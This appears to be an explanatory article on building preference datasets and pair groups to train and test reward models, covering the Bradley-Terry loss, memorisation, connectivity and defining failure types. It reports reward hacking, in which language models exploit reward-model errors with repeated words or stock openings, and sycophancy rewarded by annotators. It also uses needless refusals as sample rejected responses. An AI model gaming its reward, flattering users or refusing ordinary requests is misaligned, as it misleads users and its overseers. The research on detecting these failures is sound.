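# Preference datasets for training and testing reward models on different kinds of failure

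## What a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of AI chat systems use reward models because nobody has written a formula for a good answer to an open question. They train a reward model on preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one that a judge marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). The judge may be a paid annotator, an expert, another AI model or a program that checks answers. Most pairs compare whatever responses language models happened to produce. Pairs can also be built deliberately, with the same chosen response each time and a rejected response that fails in a different, known way. Such pairs can be used to train a reward model or to test which failures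 a trained one misses.

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This last step usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

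Best-of-N selection is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert notes that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques that use extra computation on a single query. In both RLHF and best-of-N selection, scoring errors lead to mistakes in the answers users get.

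Preference datasets have raters compare responses instead of grading each one, mostly because comparing is easier. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer. The drawback is that the comparisons then have to be converted back into scores.

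### From comparisons to scores

The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that item i beats item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = e^r, lets the score r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing through by e^(r_i) then gives the form that reward models use. For a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

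P(chosen preferred) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

In practice r is a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into one number. Training looks for the settings that make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. If the pairs are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum. The loss for one pair is therefore

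loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

and training lowers its average over the dataset.

Both formulas contain only a difference of scores, so adding 5 to every response's score changes nothing. Zhao proves the slightly stronger result that the added amount can differ for every prompt without changing the preference probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary for each prompt. If a reward model gives 3.1 to an answer about soup and 1.4 to an answer about tax law, the loss has not made those two numbers comparable. A high score also doesn't mean that a response is good, because training only pushed it above some other response to the same prompt.

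The margin is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. The table shows the loss at several margins. Its last column gives the steepness of the loss, 1 − σ(margin), which measures how strongly training on the pair still pushes the two scores apart.

| Margin | P(chosen preferred) | Loss | Pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
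| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

During training, a preference pair affects the reward model strongly if the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, but hardly at all if the chosen response already scores much higher, whatever the reason for that margin.

The Bradley-Terry model rests on assumptions that real judgements often break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C; a single number for each response captures them; only the difference between two such numbers affects the probability; and the pairs are independent, with no effect of who did the labelling. The single-number assumption probably matters most for the study of failures. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what that number has to reflect: helpfulness,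 honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the layout of the comparison screen.

### Counting correct verdicts

Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this accuracy over pairs that the model did not see in training and counts a tie as half correct. Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, so the tie rule seldom changes the result.

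Accuracy uses only the sign of each margin. A reward model that scores the chosen response 0.01 above the rejected one gets the same credit as one that scores it 6 above, although a small rewording might reverse the narrower ranking. Razin and colleagues also define a much stricter standard for tasks where every response is either correct or incorrect. A reward model is a "verifier with margin δ" if, for every prompt in the task, it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. A verifier has perfect accuracy on any test set for the task. But a reward model with perfect accuracy on a test set is not necessarily a verifier, because the test set contains only a few of the possible wrong answers and the model can still score others above a correct one.

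Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of a reward model's usefulness. Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy" because developers ultimately want a language model that behaves well after training against the reward model.

### Why a correct verdict does not reveal its reason

In one invented pair, the prompt is "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" The chosen response is "At about 84 °C. Air pressure up there is a little over half its value at sea level, so water boils at a lower temperature." The rejected response is "What a brilliant question! Water boils at 100 °C."

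A reward model gets the pair right if it scores the chosen response higher. It may do so because it detected the wrong temperature in the rejected response, but it may also have favoured the longer text or the one with an explanation, or marked down the gushing opening. A reward model that has learned no physics could therefore get this pair right every time.

A little algebra makes the problem plainer. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of three features: w₁ times correctness, plus w₂ times length, plus w₃ times freedom from flattery. The margin would then be

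margin = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃

where each d is the difference between the two responses in that feature. Training pushes the sum up, and for the Mont Blanc pair a large enough weight on any one feature does the job. More pairs of the same kind do not help. If the correct response is also the longer one by the same proportion throughout the dataset, no quantity of data can separate w₁ from w₂. And once length alone has produced a margin of 4, the pull on the scores has dropped from 0.50 to 0.02, which leaves very little pressure to learn anything about boiling points.

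Now replace the rejected response with a copy of the chosen one in which 84 has become 96. Length and flattery no longer differ, d₂ and d₃ are zero, and the sign of the margin depends on w₁ alone. (Real reward models are not weighted sums of three tidy features, and most failures are harder to isolate than a wrong number. But the logic carries over.)

Zhao makes the same point with a medical prompt. The chosen answer is more cautious and admits uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and leaves out an important caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how they would rank two longer answers. The reward model has to estimate these preferences from many such comparisons, and the data does little to constrain those estimates outside the range it covers.

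Experimental evidence indicates that reward models trained on the same pairs can learn different rules for telling good responses from bad. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with the same pairs and the same loss. One kind took its score from an added layer, as described above. The other computed it from the probability that the language model gives to the response, relative to the probability before training. On test responses that had been paraphrased or translated, the probability-based kind was usually less accurate than the other, which the researchers attribute to its heavier reliance on the particular words in a response. It did about as well or better on mathematics and code, so it was not simply the weaker model.

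### Failure types and shortcut cues

A reward model might learn to recognize failure types or shortcut cues. A failure type, also called a failure mode, is a defined way in which a response can be bad, such as a factual error, flattery, a needless refusal or an ignored instruction. A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts which response is rated higher in a dataset without making that response better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) warns that preference learning can reward attributes that predict the labels without tracking quality.

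Length is the standard example of a shortcut cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are overrepresented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, and a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality. The paper also argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated cues at once, which is consistent with the algebra above.

A reward model can also use the identity of the writer as a cue. Lambert reports that the developers of two open language models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, built preference data in which Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B, a model of the same family with about a fiftieth of the parameters, wrote the rejected ones. They trained language models directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. A reward model trained on such pairs could lower its loss just by learning to recognise the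 larger model's prose. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores do correlate with the styles of individual language models, though only weakly on average.

The distinction is less clear for sycophantic responses, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Sycophancy is a type of failure, but *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that human annotators systematically reward it. In data from such annotators, the chosen response can be the sycophantic one, and a reward model that learns the labels faithfully will learn to score sycophancy higher.

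In reward hacking, the language model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model, without answering any better. Lambert's examples are long, confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful than before, and rare word fragments repeated over and over because the reward model happens to score them highly. Typically, the score keeps rising through training while the quality of the answers, measured some other way, peaks and then falls.

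### What an overall accuracy can hide

A single accuracy figure can hide a reward model's failure on one kind of pair. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, for example, the rejected response might be plainly incompetent in 900 and competent but flattering in the other 100. A reward model that judges 95% of the first group correctly but only 10% of the second gets 855 + 10 = 865 pairs right, a respectable-looking accuracy of 86.5%. Yet it does far worse than chance on the flattery pairs, and training a language model against it would reward flattery.

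Something similar happens on real benchmarks. *SteerRM* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that many reward models score close to chance on the Hard setting of RM-Bench, a reward model test set. That setting controls for style, which suggests that a good part of the models' success elsewhere came from relying on style.

The remedy is to decide in advance what the rejected response gets wrong. Zhao stresses that this choice matters a great deal. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusals or format and nothing about subtle untruths. If the two responses are too similar, judges disagree and the labels become noisy and expensive. Planting a known failure in an otherwise good response eases the second problem, as long as the failure really makes the response worse, because the label no longer depends on a judge noticing the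 difference. A dataset that pairs one chosen response with several rejected ones, each with a different planted failure (a pair group), can be used to measure accuracy separately for each failure type. This would have revealed the 10% accuracy on flattery immediately.

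## Pairing one chosen response with several kinds of rejected response

The design can be pictured as a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each failure type. Each cell holds a rejected response to that row's prompt that shows that column's type of failure. Each row also has one chosen response, which is paired with every rejected response in the row. Here are three invented rows.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Wrong fact | Flattery | Padding | Needless refusal |
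|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which year did the Suez Canal open? | 1869, with a line of background | Says 1896 | Praises the question, then answers | Gives the year three times | Won't discuss canals |
| How long do I boil an egg for a firm yolk? | About ten minutes | Says two minutes | Praises the user's cooking, then answers | Adds a history of boiling | Won't advise on hot water |
| What does "ad hoc" mean? | "For this particular purpose", with an example | Says "for ever" | Praises the user's curiosity, then answers | Repeats the definition in new words | Won't translate Latin |

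Each rejected response forms a preference pair with the chosen response in its row, so the 15 responses in this table make 12 pairs. Twelve pairs with no shared responses would require 24. Sharing chosen responses helps most if an expert has to write or check them.

*PRMB* (2026), a reward model benchmark for counselling dialogues, uses a similar layout. It pairs one reference response per query with four rejected responses. These four are sampled from language models, though, and do not each have one failure deliberately added.

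### One group with its scores

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Suez Canal row as follows. The scores are invented, and the last column shows how strongly training on the pair moves the two scores.

| Response | Score | Margin | P(chosen preferred) | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after about ten years of construction." | 2.0 | | | |
| Wrong date: the same sentence with 1896 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
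| Flattery: "What a superb question! You have a historian's mind." and then the chosen sentence | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Padding: the chosen sentence, and then "The year of its opening was therefore 1869, which is to say that it opened in 1869." | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Refusal: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with questions about canals." | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The model ranks three of the four pairs correctly. It scores the refusal far below the chosen response, the answer with the wrong date clearly below it, and the flattering answer only slightly below it, but it scores the padded answer above it.

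### What the shared chosen response buys

Write r⁺ for the score of the chosen response, and r_a and r_b for the scores of two rejected responses in the same group. The difference between their margins is

(r⁺ − r_a) − (r⁺ − r_b) = r_b − r_a

The chosen response's score cancels when one margin is subtracted from another. In the example, the flattery margin exceeds the padding margin by 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7, and the padded answer outscores the flattering one by the same amount, 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7. Anything that changes the chosen response's score, such as its style or the difficulty of the question, shifts all four margins equally.

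Separate pairs don't have this property. Suppose the padding pair had used another good answer, one that the model happened to score at 3.0. Its margin would be 0.7 instead of −0.3, and the model would seem to handle padding better than flattery. These chance differences might average out over a whole dataset, but they might not with a few dozen pairs per failure type. They never arise in a pair group, where the average difference between two columns is the average row-by-row difference between the rejected scores.

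The chosen response's score, r⁺, cancels only in differences between margins. Pairwise accuracy depends on the sign of each margin, which still depends on r⁺. If the model scored the chosen response at 2.4 because of an irrelevant feature of its style, the padding pair would be ranked correctly and the group's accuracy would rise from 75% to 100%. The comparison among the four failure types would still be fair, because they share the same chosen response, but all four results would overstate the model's performance. A difference between two columns also depends on how much of each flaw was added. A comparison of one extra sentence of padding with two sentences of flattery applies to those particular texts, and three paragraphs of padding might give a different result.

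### A response that always wins

The design's main cost shows up in the gradient, which describes how training moves each score. The loss for the group is the sum of the losses for its pairs:

L = −Σ log σ(r⁺ − r_k), with k running over the four rejected responses

Differentiating gives a downward pull of 1 − σ(r⁺ − r_k) on each rejected response, and on the chosen response an upward pull equal to the sum of all four:

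0.18 + 0.40 + 0.57 + 0.05 ≈ 1.21

(The rounded figures add up to 1.20, but the unrounded ones add up to 1.21.) The padded answer accounts for nearly half of the total. No pair pushes the chosen response's score down, so a reward model can lower its loss on all four pairs by learning to recognise that one text, without learning anything about dates, flattery, padding or refusals.

How easily it can do so depends on how the rejected responses were produced. A feature that both responses share drops out of the margin, as in the Mont Blanc pair with 84 changed to 96. The flattering and padded answers contain the chosen sentence word for word, so a model that rewarded that sentence would reward all three. Recognising the sentence helps only against the refusal and the wrong-date answer, and the latter differs from it only in the year. If someone had written the rejected responses from scratch,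 any odd wording in the chosen response would separate it from all four. Close copies therefore make recognising the chosen sentence less useful, although a sufficiently flexible model could still learn to favour the sentence when it appears alone.

There is good evidence that reward models memorise. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, with each pair included in 20 of them. For each pair, they calculated the average probability that the models trained on it gave to the correct preference, then subtracted the average for the models not trained on it. A large difference means that the models had memorised the pair and could not get it right by a general rule.

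Their two datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs), consist of human judgements. Neither contains pair groups, but two of the results are relevant to the design. The models memorised pairs in which users had rated the chosen response far above the rejected one, although such obvious pairs ought to need the least memorising. In a pair group, these would probably be the pairs with refusals. (The training loss for PRISM also used the ratings, which might have encouraged this, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss did not use them.) On PRISM, the most memorised pairs also tended to have very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. The models had learned to favour length, so they had to learn these exceptions one at a time. Every pair in a padding column is such an exception. High accuracy on the padding pairs in the training data may therefore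 not carry over to new prompts, and if a group is split between the training and test sets, even the test result is suspect.

### Shuffling and overfitting

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early problem with reusing responses across pairs. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They attribute this to each response being used in as many as K − 1 separate updates. The model already tended to overfit when it saw its data a second time, and shuffling made it see the same responses up to eight times in one pass.

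Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by treating all the comparisons from a prompt as a single batch element, so that the comparisons contribute to one update together. The model also processes each response only once, instead of once for every comparison it appears in. They report that the overfitting went away and that validation accuracy improved a great deal. According to Lambert, grouping comparisons by prompt is still the usual practice, with the loss averaged over each prompt's comparisons so that prompts with more responses don't count for more.

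Larger datasets have not removed the problem. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes reward models that memorised their training data so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass. Cohere's developers trained for one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, and then trained on about 350,000 better ones.

The same remedy applies to pair groups. The chosen response takes part in four updates per pass if the four Suez pairs are scattered through the dataset, but only one if they are kept together and their losses are averaged. The pull on it in that one update is 1.21 / 4 ≈ 0.30. Because the chosen response still wins every comparison, this pull is still upward and as large as the pulls on the four rejected responses combined.

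Some datasets limit reuse instead. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) caps the number of pairs in which any one response may appear, so that a few responses can't dominate the data. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the cap at two to prevent overfitting, though in a model that learns to answer directly from the pairs rather than in a reward model. A cap of two would split the Suez group in half, so two of its failure types would need a second chosen response. Comparisons between the two halves would then lose the cancellation.

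A developer can also test whether a reward model has learned the wording of its chosen responses. In one controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used only four hand-written chosen answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and assigned them to the prompts at random. They then measured accuracy on both the original answers and paraphrases. The same check works for pair groups. If accuracy is much lower on paraphrases of the chosen responses, the model was probably relying on their wording.

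### No order among the failures

In the example the refusal scores lowest, then the wrong date, then the flattery, then the padding. The labels contain no order of severity that the model could have learned, because every pair compares the chosen response with a rejected one, and no pair compares two rejected responses.

The loss is a sum with one term for each rejected response, and every term has the same form. If the refusal and the padded answer swap scores, so that the refusal gets 2.3 and the padding −1.0, the group loss stays at 1.62. All 24 ways of assigning the four scores to the rejected responses fit the labels equally well. More training doesn't determine the order either, because the loss keeps falling as all four margins grow and never reaches a minimum where the scores would settle. Any order that appears must come from what the underlying language model already represents,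 from other prompts, or from how easy each failure is to detect.

Pairing one chosen response with several kinds of rejected response doesn't show which rejected response is worse. This matters in best-of-N selection when every candidate is flawed, because the reward model then has to rank, say, a flattering answer against a wrong one.

Graded labels would help by giving the loss a minimum. Suppose 99% of judges prefer the chosen response to the refusal and 60% prefer it to the flattering answer. At the minimum, the chosen response scores log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 points above the refusal and log(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.4 points above the flattering answer. The flattering answer therefore scores 4.2 points above the refusal, although nobody compared the two. *Command A* describes labels of roughly this kind, some of which depend on how strongly people preferred one response. When a failure is planted,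 the label usually comes from how the pair was built, in which case the chosen response always wins.

### How well the comparisons connect

A set of comparisons has to pin down scores for responses that it never contained. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure of how well it can do this, which they call the connectivity degree. Take two possible scoring functions, f and g. They may give almost the same margins on all the training comparisons and still rank test responses quite differently, in which case the training data cannot tell which one is right. The connectivity degree looks for the worst case of this kind:

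connectivity = minimum over f and g of [ average of (f's margin − g's margin)² over the training comparisons ] / [ variance of f − g over the test responses to a prompt ]

If the value is close to zero, some pair of functions looks the same in training and differs at test time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the learned margins is at most proportional to 1/connectivity, multiplied by a term that depends on the amount of data and the flexibility of the model. Accuracy depends on the true margins as well, because a large true margin keeps its sign even if the estimate is somewhat off. For any threshold k,

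accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

The simplest case has one prompt and a handful of responses, each with its own free score. If each response is a point and each comparison is a line, the connectivity degree is the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records which points are linked and how often. It is 1.25 for one chosen response against four rejected ones, and 2.5 for all ten possible pairs among the five responses, which halves the bound on the error for the same number of judgements. A chain, in which each response is compared only with the next one, gives about 0.48. Pair groups fall between the chain and the full set of pairs because they link any two rejected responses, but only through the chosen one. These figures assume that labels follow Bradley-Terry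 probabilities, so the lower-scored response sometimes wins. If the chosen response always wins, the figures describe only the layout of the comparisons, and the order of severity among the rejected responses is still missing.

If every rejected response is a close copy of the chosen one with a single planted failure, the training margins measure only how a reward model scores those failures. Two reward models could score all of them alike but score tone or clarity differently, and no training pair would reveal it. On a test set where tone varies, connectivity would be at or near zero. Isolating a planted failure makes it informative but also makes the dataset narrow, which is a good reason to mix pair groups with ordinary preference data when training a reward model.

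Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data, with 16 items whose true scores they knew. They varied the rejected items from very bad to nearly as good as the chosen ones. Connectivity was low at both extremes. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, although high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. This suggests that the rejected responses in a pair group should vary in severity, rather than all being blatant refusals or all being slips that a careful reader would miss.

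They then trained a simple reward model, a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, separately on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all four versions on the same UltraFeedback questions, relabelled by a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
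| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP produced the smallest margins but still outperformed PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, which concentrate on safety and connect poorly to general questions. UltraFeedback did best, with large margins and fairly good connectivity, but it had the advantage of being tested on data similar to its own. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. The result fits the theory, which would be worth taking seriously even without it, but four datasets are too few to establish much of a relationship.

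### Independent pairs

An alternative is to sample the two responses independently. Pukdee and colleagues show that if, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one distribution and the rejected response independently from another, the Bradley-Terry model fits the resulting preferences exactly. They warn that the model may not fit if one response is an edited version of the other, which is how many planted failures are made.

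A poor fit doesn't always prevent a model from learning good scores. In another synthetic test, the researchers altered the preferences so that no set of scores could reproduce them. With 131,072 training comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.028 for preferences that scores could reproduce. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, but the researchers had designed the alteration to preserve that target, so the test doesn't show that rankings are always preserved when the fit is poor.

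The formula behind the exact fit also reveals a drawback of independent sampling. The score that the model learns is

r(x, y) = log [ probability that the "good" source writes y / probability that the "bad" source writes y ]

When a large model wrote the chosen responses and a small one wrote the rejected responses, as in data like Olmo 3's, the reward model that best fits the data is one that detects which model wrote each response. Quality matters only as far as it helps tell the two apart. Verhoeven and colleagues found that on PRISM, where the responses came from 21 models, the identity of the writer was among the strongest predictors of what a reward model memorised. Pair groups made by editing avoid much of this problem because most of the text in both responses has the same origin.

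### Full rankings

Ranking all five responses adds the comparisons between rejected responses that a pair group lacks. Suppose a judge puts the Suez answers in this order: good, padded, flattering, refusal, wrong date. At the scores in the example, the chosen response still gets a total upward pull of 1.21. The refusal, which the pair group only pulls down, now gets an upward pull of 0.67, because the judge ranks it above the wrong date and the model does not. The wrong date gets a downward pull of 1.39.

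The difficulty is deciding how to order the responses. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a fixed rule for answers to legal questions that come with a supplied text. If the text contains the answer, the rule compares responses first on whether they try to answer, then on whether the text supports what they say, then on correctness and finally on completeness. The first criterion on which two responses differ determines which is preferred. If the text doesn't contain the answer, declining to answer is preferred to answering, and no other criterion applies. The rule produced 1,220 usable pairs from 3,600 comparisons, and the rest were ties. The dataset records what decided each pair, so accuracy can still be measured for each type of failure.

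Such a rule is reasonable when the failures have a natural order. For example, most lawyers would prefer an incomplete answer to an invented precedent. It is harder to say whether two sentences of flattery are worse than two sentences of padding, so ranking them would train the reward model on a guess.

### Responses that win once and lose once

A reward model gains nothing from recognising a particular response if every response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. For example, the dataset could include a second prompt, "In which year did the Panama Canal open?", with the good answer "The Panama Canal opened in August 1914." Each canal's answer is then chosen under its own prompt and rejected under the other. A bonus for recognising the Suez answer raises the margin in one pair and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the model has to use the prompt.

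*PairPref* (2026) applies the idea to AI assistants that remember their users' preferences. Each item has one preference, one request and two situations, one in which the preference should guide the answer and one in which the assistant should set it aside. Both situations have the same four candidate replies. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without saying so, and one answers an unrelated task. An assistant gets credit only if it picks the right reply in both situations, so one that always picks the same reply gets none.

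*PairPref* tests assistants and doesn't train reward models, so it provides no evidence that reward models trained this way generalise better. The scheme also suits some failures much more than others. An answer to the wrong question is easy to reuse as the right answer to another question, and a refusal can be the better response to a dangerous request. Gushing flattery is harder to reuse because it seems unlikely to be the better response unless the prompt asks for it.

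### Fixing the rejected response instead

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the prompt and the rejected response fixed and varies the chosen response, using rules that strip out formatting, shorten redundant text or neutralise the tone while leaving the content alone. The fixed response's score again cancels out, so the change in the margin equals the change in the chosen response's score. Since the content is supposed to be unchanged, a large shift means that the reward model was relying on presentation.

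Liu and colleagues use this to weight each training pair. They average the size of the pair's margin shifts and add a penalty for each variant that scores below the rejected response. The pair's weight is 1 minus this total sensitivity, with a floor of 0.1. Suppose a plainer version of the Suez answer scores 1.7 instead of 2.0. Its margin over the flattering answer shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 but stays positive, so no penalty applies and the pair gets a weight of 0.7. The method recomputes the weights throughout training because the model's behavior changes. Fixing the weights before training gave worse results than ordinary training.

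They tested the method on two reward models built on Qwen3 language models. On the Hard setting of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the one with 8 billion. These are decent gains from a low base, but they only brought the smaller model up to the level of random guessing. Accuracy on the Easy setting hardly changed, and training required about 12% more resources.

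*DynaCF* also tests adding the variants to the training data as extra preference pairs, which is the mirror image of training on pair groups. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 72.6% with a small weight on the extra pairs and to 71.8% with a larger one. This suggests that more pairs around one shared response don't necessarily help. It doesn't settle whether pair groups help, because the variants in *DynaCF* are all meant to be equally good and teach the model nothing new about failure, whereas each rejected response in a pair group is bad in a different way.

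## Defining the failure types and assigning pairs to them

Developers have to define the failure types before they can assign pairs to them. Wrong facts, flattery, padding and needless refusals made a convenient example because they are easy to tell apart. In real data, the same response may be padded, slightly wrong and too timid, and its label depends on how the developers defined the types.

### Where lists of failures come from

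Failure types can come from a written standard for good answers, with one type for each requirement a response can break. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* adapts the criteria of ContextualJudgeBench, an existing test set of answers that have to rest on a supplied text. It keeps refusal, faithfulness to the text and completeness. It drops conciseness, partly because that is often a matter of taste in legal answers, and adds correctness, because an answer can follow the supplied text and still reach the wrong legal conclusion. A list made this way leaves out failures that nobody thought to write down, and may include some that models rarely make.

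One way to define failure types is to read real errors. For *Agent-RewardBench*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) built 1,136 preference pairs from the work of AI agents that operate websites, plan trips or act in virtual houses. They annotated 50 samples by hand and found six kinds of error.

| Category | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Understanding error | Misread the task |
| Missing steps | Left out a step that the task needs |
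| Hallucination | Described something that is not on the screen |
| Repeated steps | Did part of the task again |
| Not clear | Described its next action too vaguely |
| Wrong action | Took the wrong branch of the task |

Fifty samples will include the common errors but can easily miss rarer ones. A failure that accounts for 2% of errors has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of not appearing. The categories also overlap. An agent that misreads its task will usually then take a wrong action, and Men and colleagues give no rule for choosing between the two labels.

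Designers can also write the failures themselves. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that grades responses against a list of criteria, some of which subtract points when a response shows a specified "anti-pattern". One of its test sets, CHARM-100, contains 100 chatbot conversations that a language model wrote to specification. Some combine qualities that seldom occur together, such as false content and natural prose, so a judge that relies on overall impression will misgrade them. The drawback is that both the conversations and their reference labels are synthetic.

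A more recent approach is to record what a reward model rewards by mistake. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write counselling replies and short stories that preference reward models would score highly. Every five training steps, another language model read 32 responses with their scores, looked for flaws in those that scored above average for their prompt, and could add one flaw to a list. A judge model then checked every new response against the list, and each flaw it found lowered the response's score by 0.5 points.

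Over 200 steps, this produced 20 flaws for counselling and 15 for stories. Most designers would list some of these, such as asking several questions at once, but others are much odder, such as stories in which the sceptic is convinced immediately. Without the penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". On an outside counselling benchmark scored from 1 to 6, the model trained without penalties peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the one trained with them finished at 3.84.

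Baldo and colleagues also turned the counselling list into training data. They added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000, each pairing a high-scoring response that had none of the listed flaws with a rejected response that had at least one. The retrained reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a language model trained against it still learned to exploit it, mostly through flaws that were not on the first list. This change in flaws suggests that the retraining helped somewhat, but it also means that a list of failure types goes out of date as soon as someone optimises against the reward model trained on it.

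### What makes a failure type usable

Each failure type needs a test that a judge can apply to one response at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch borrow three rules from educational measurement: a criterion should measure one thing, describe observable behaviour and match the quality the designer cares about. "Cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" describes observable behaviour, but "demonstrates excellent research" doesn't. A criterion can easily follow the first two rules and still break the third. If the designer wants to detect padding, for example, "longer than 200 words" is a single, observable property, but a response can be that long without being padded.

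Preference pairs can't represent some real failures, because each pair covers a single prompt and some faults exist only across many conversations. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when most replies start that way. The nearest substitute is to mark down every reply that starts with "Okay", which penalizes some good replies.

Even a clear definition may be hard for a judge model to apply. On CHARM-100, Gemini-3-Flash detected 70% of the responses that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. A developer who used it to find natural examples of padding would miss most of them.

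Comparing several judges shows which definitions hold up. The legal researchers had four language models label the same responses and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges' kappa was 0.998 for whether a response answered or declined, 0.77 for correctness and 0.72 for completeness, but only 0.38 for faithfulness. They agreed on 84.3% of the faithfulness labels, but 86% of the responses were fully faithful, so chance alone would have produced 74.7% agreement. Faithfulness also has the most complicated definition of the four, with separate labels for full support, partial support, no support and contradiction.

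How a study defines failure types and assigns pairs to them can change its conclusions. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which changing how an error was defined or scored changed the ranking of the systems under test. The paper's own test gives a judge credit only if it identifies the right reason a document is faulty, since a judge can easily flag a faulty document for the wrong reason.

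The failure types also need clear boundaries. To keep faithfulness and correctness separate, the legal dataset gives the faithfulness judge the supplied passages but not the reference answer, and the correctness judge the reference answer but not the passages. It also counts a hedged response as an attempt to answer if the response calls the evidence insufficient but still gives a legal conclusion.

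Instructions to avoid overlap are less reliable. Baldo and colleagues told their model not to repeat itself and ran a second check for duplicates, yet four of the 20 counselling flaws describe overly long explanations of why a technique works. Separate accuracy scores for those four flaws would mostly measure the same thing.

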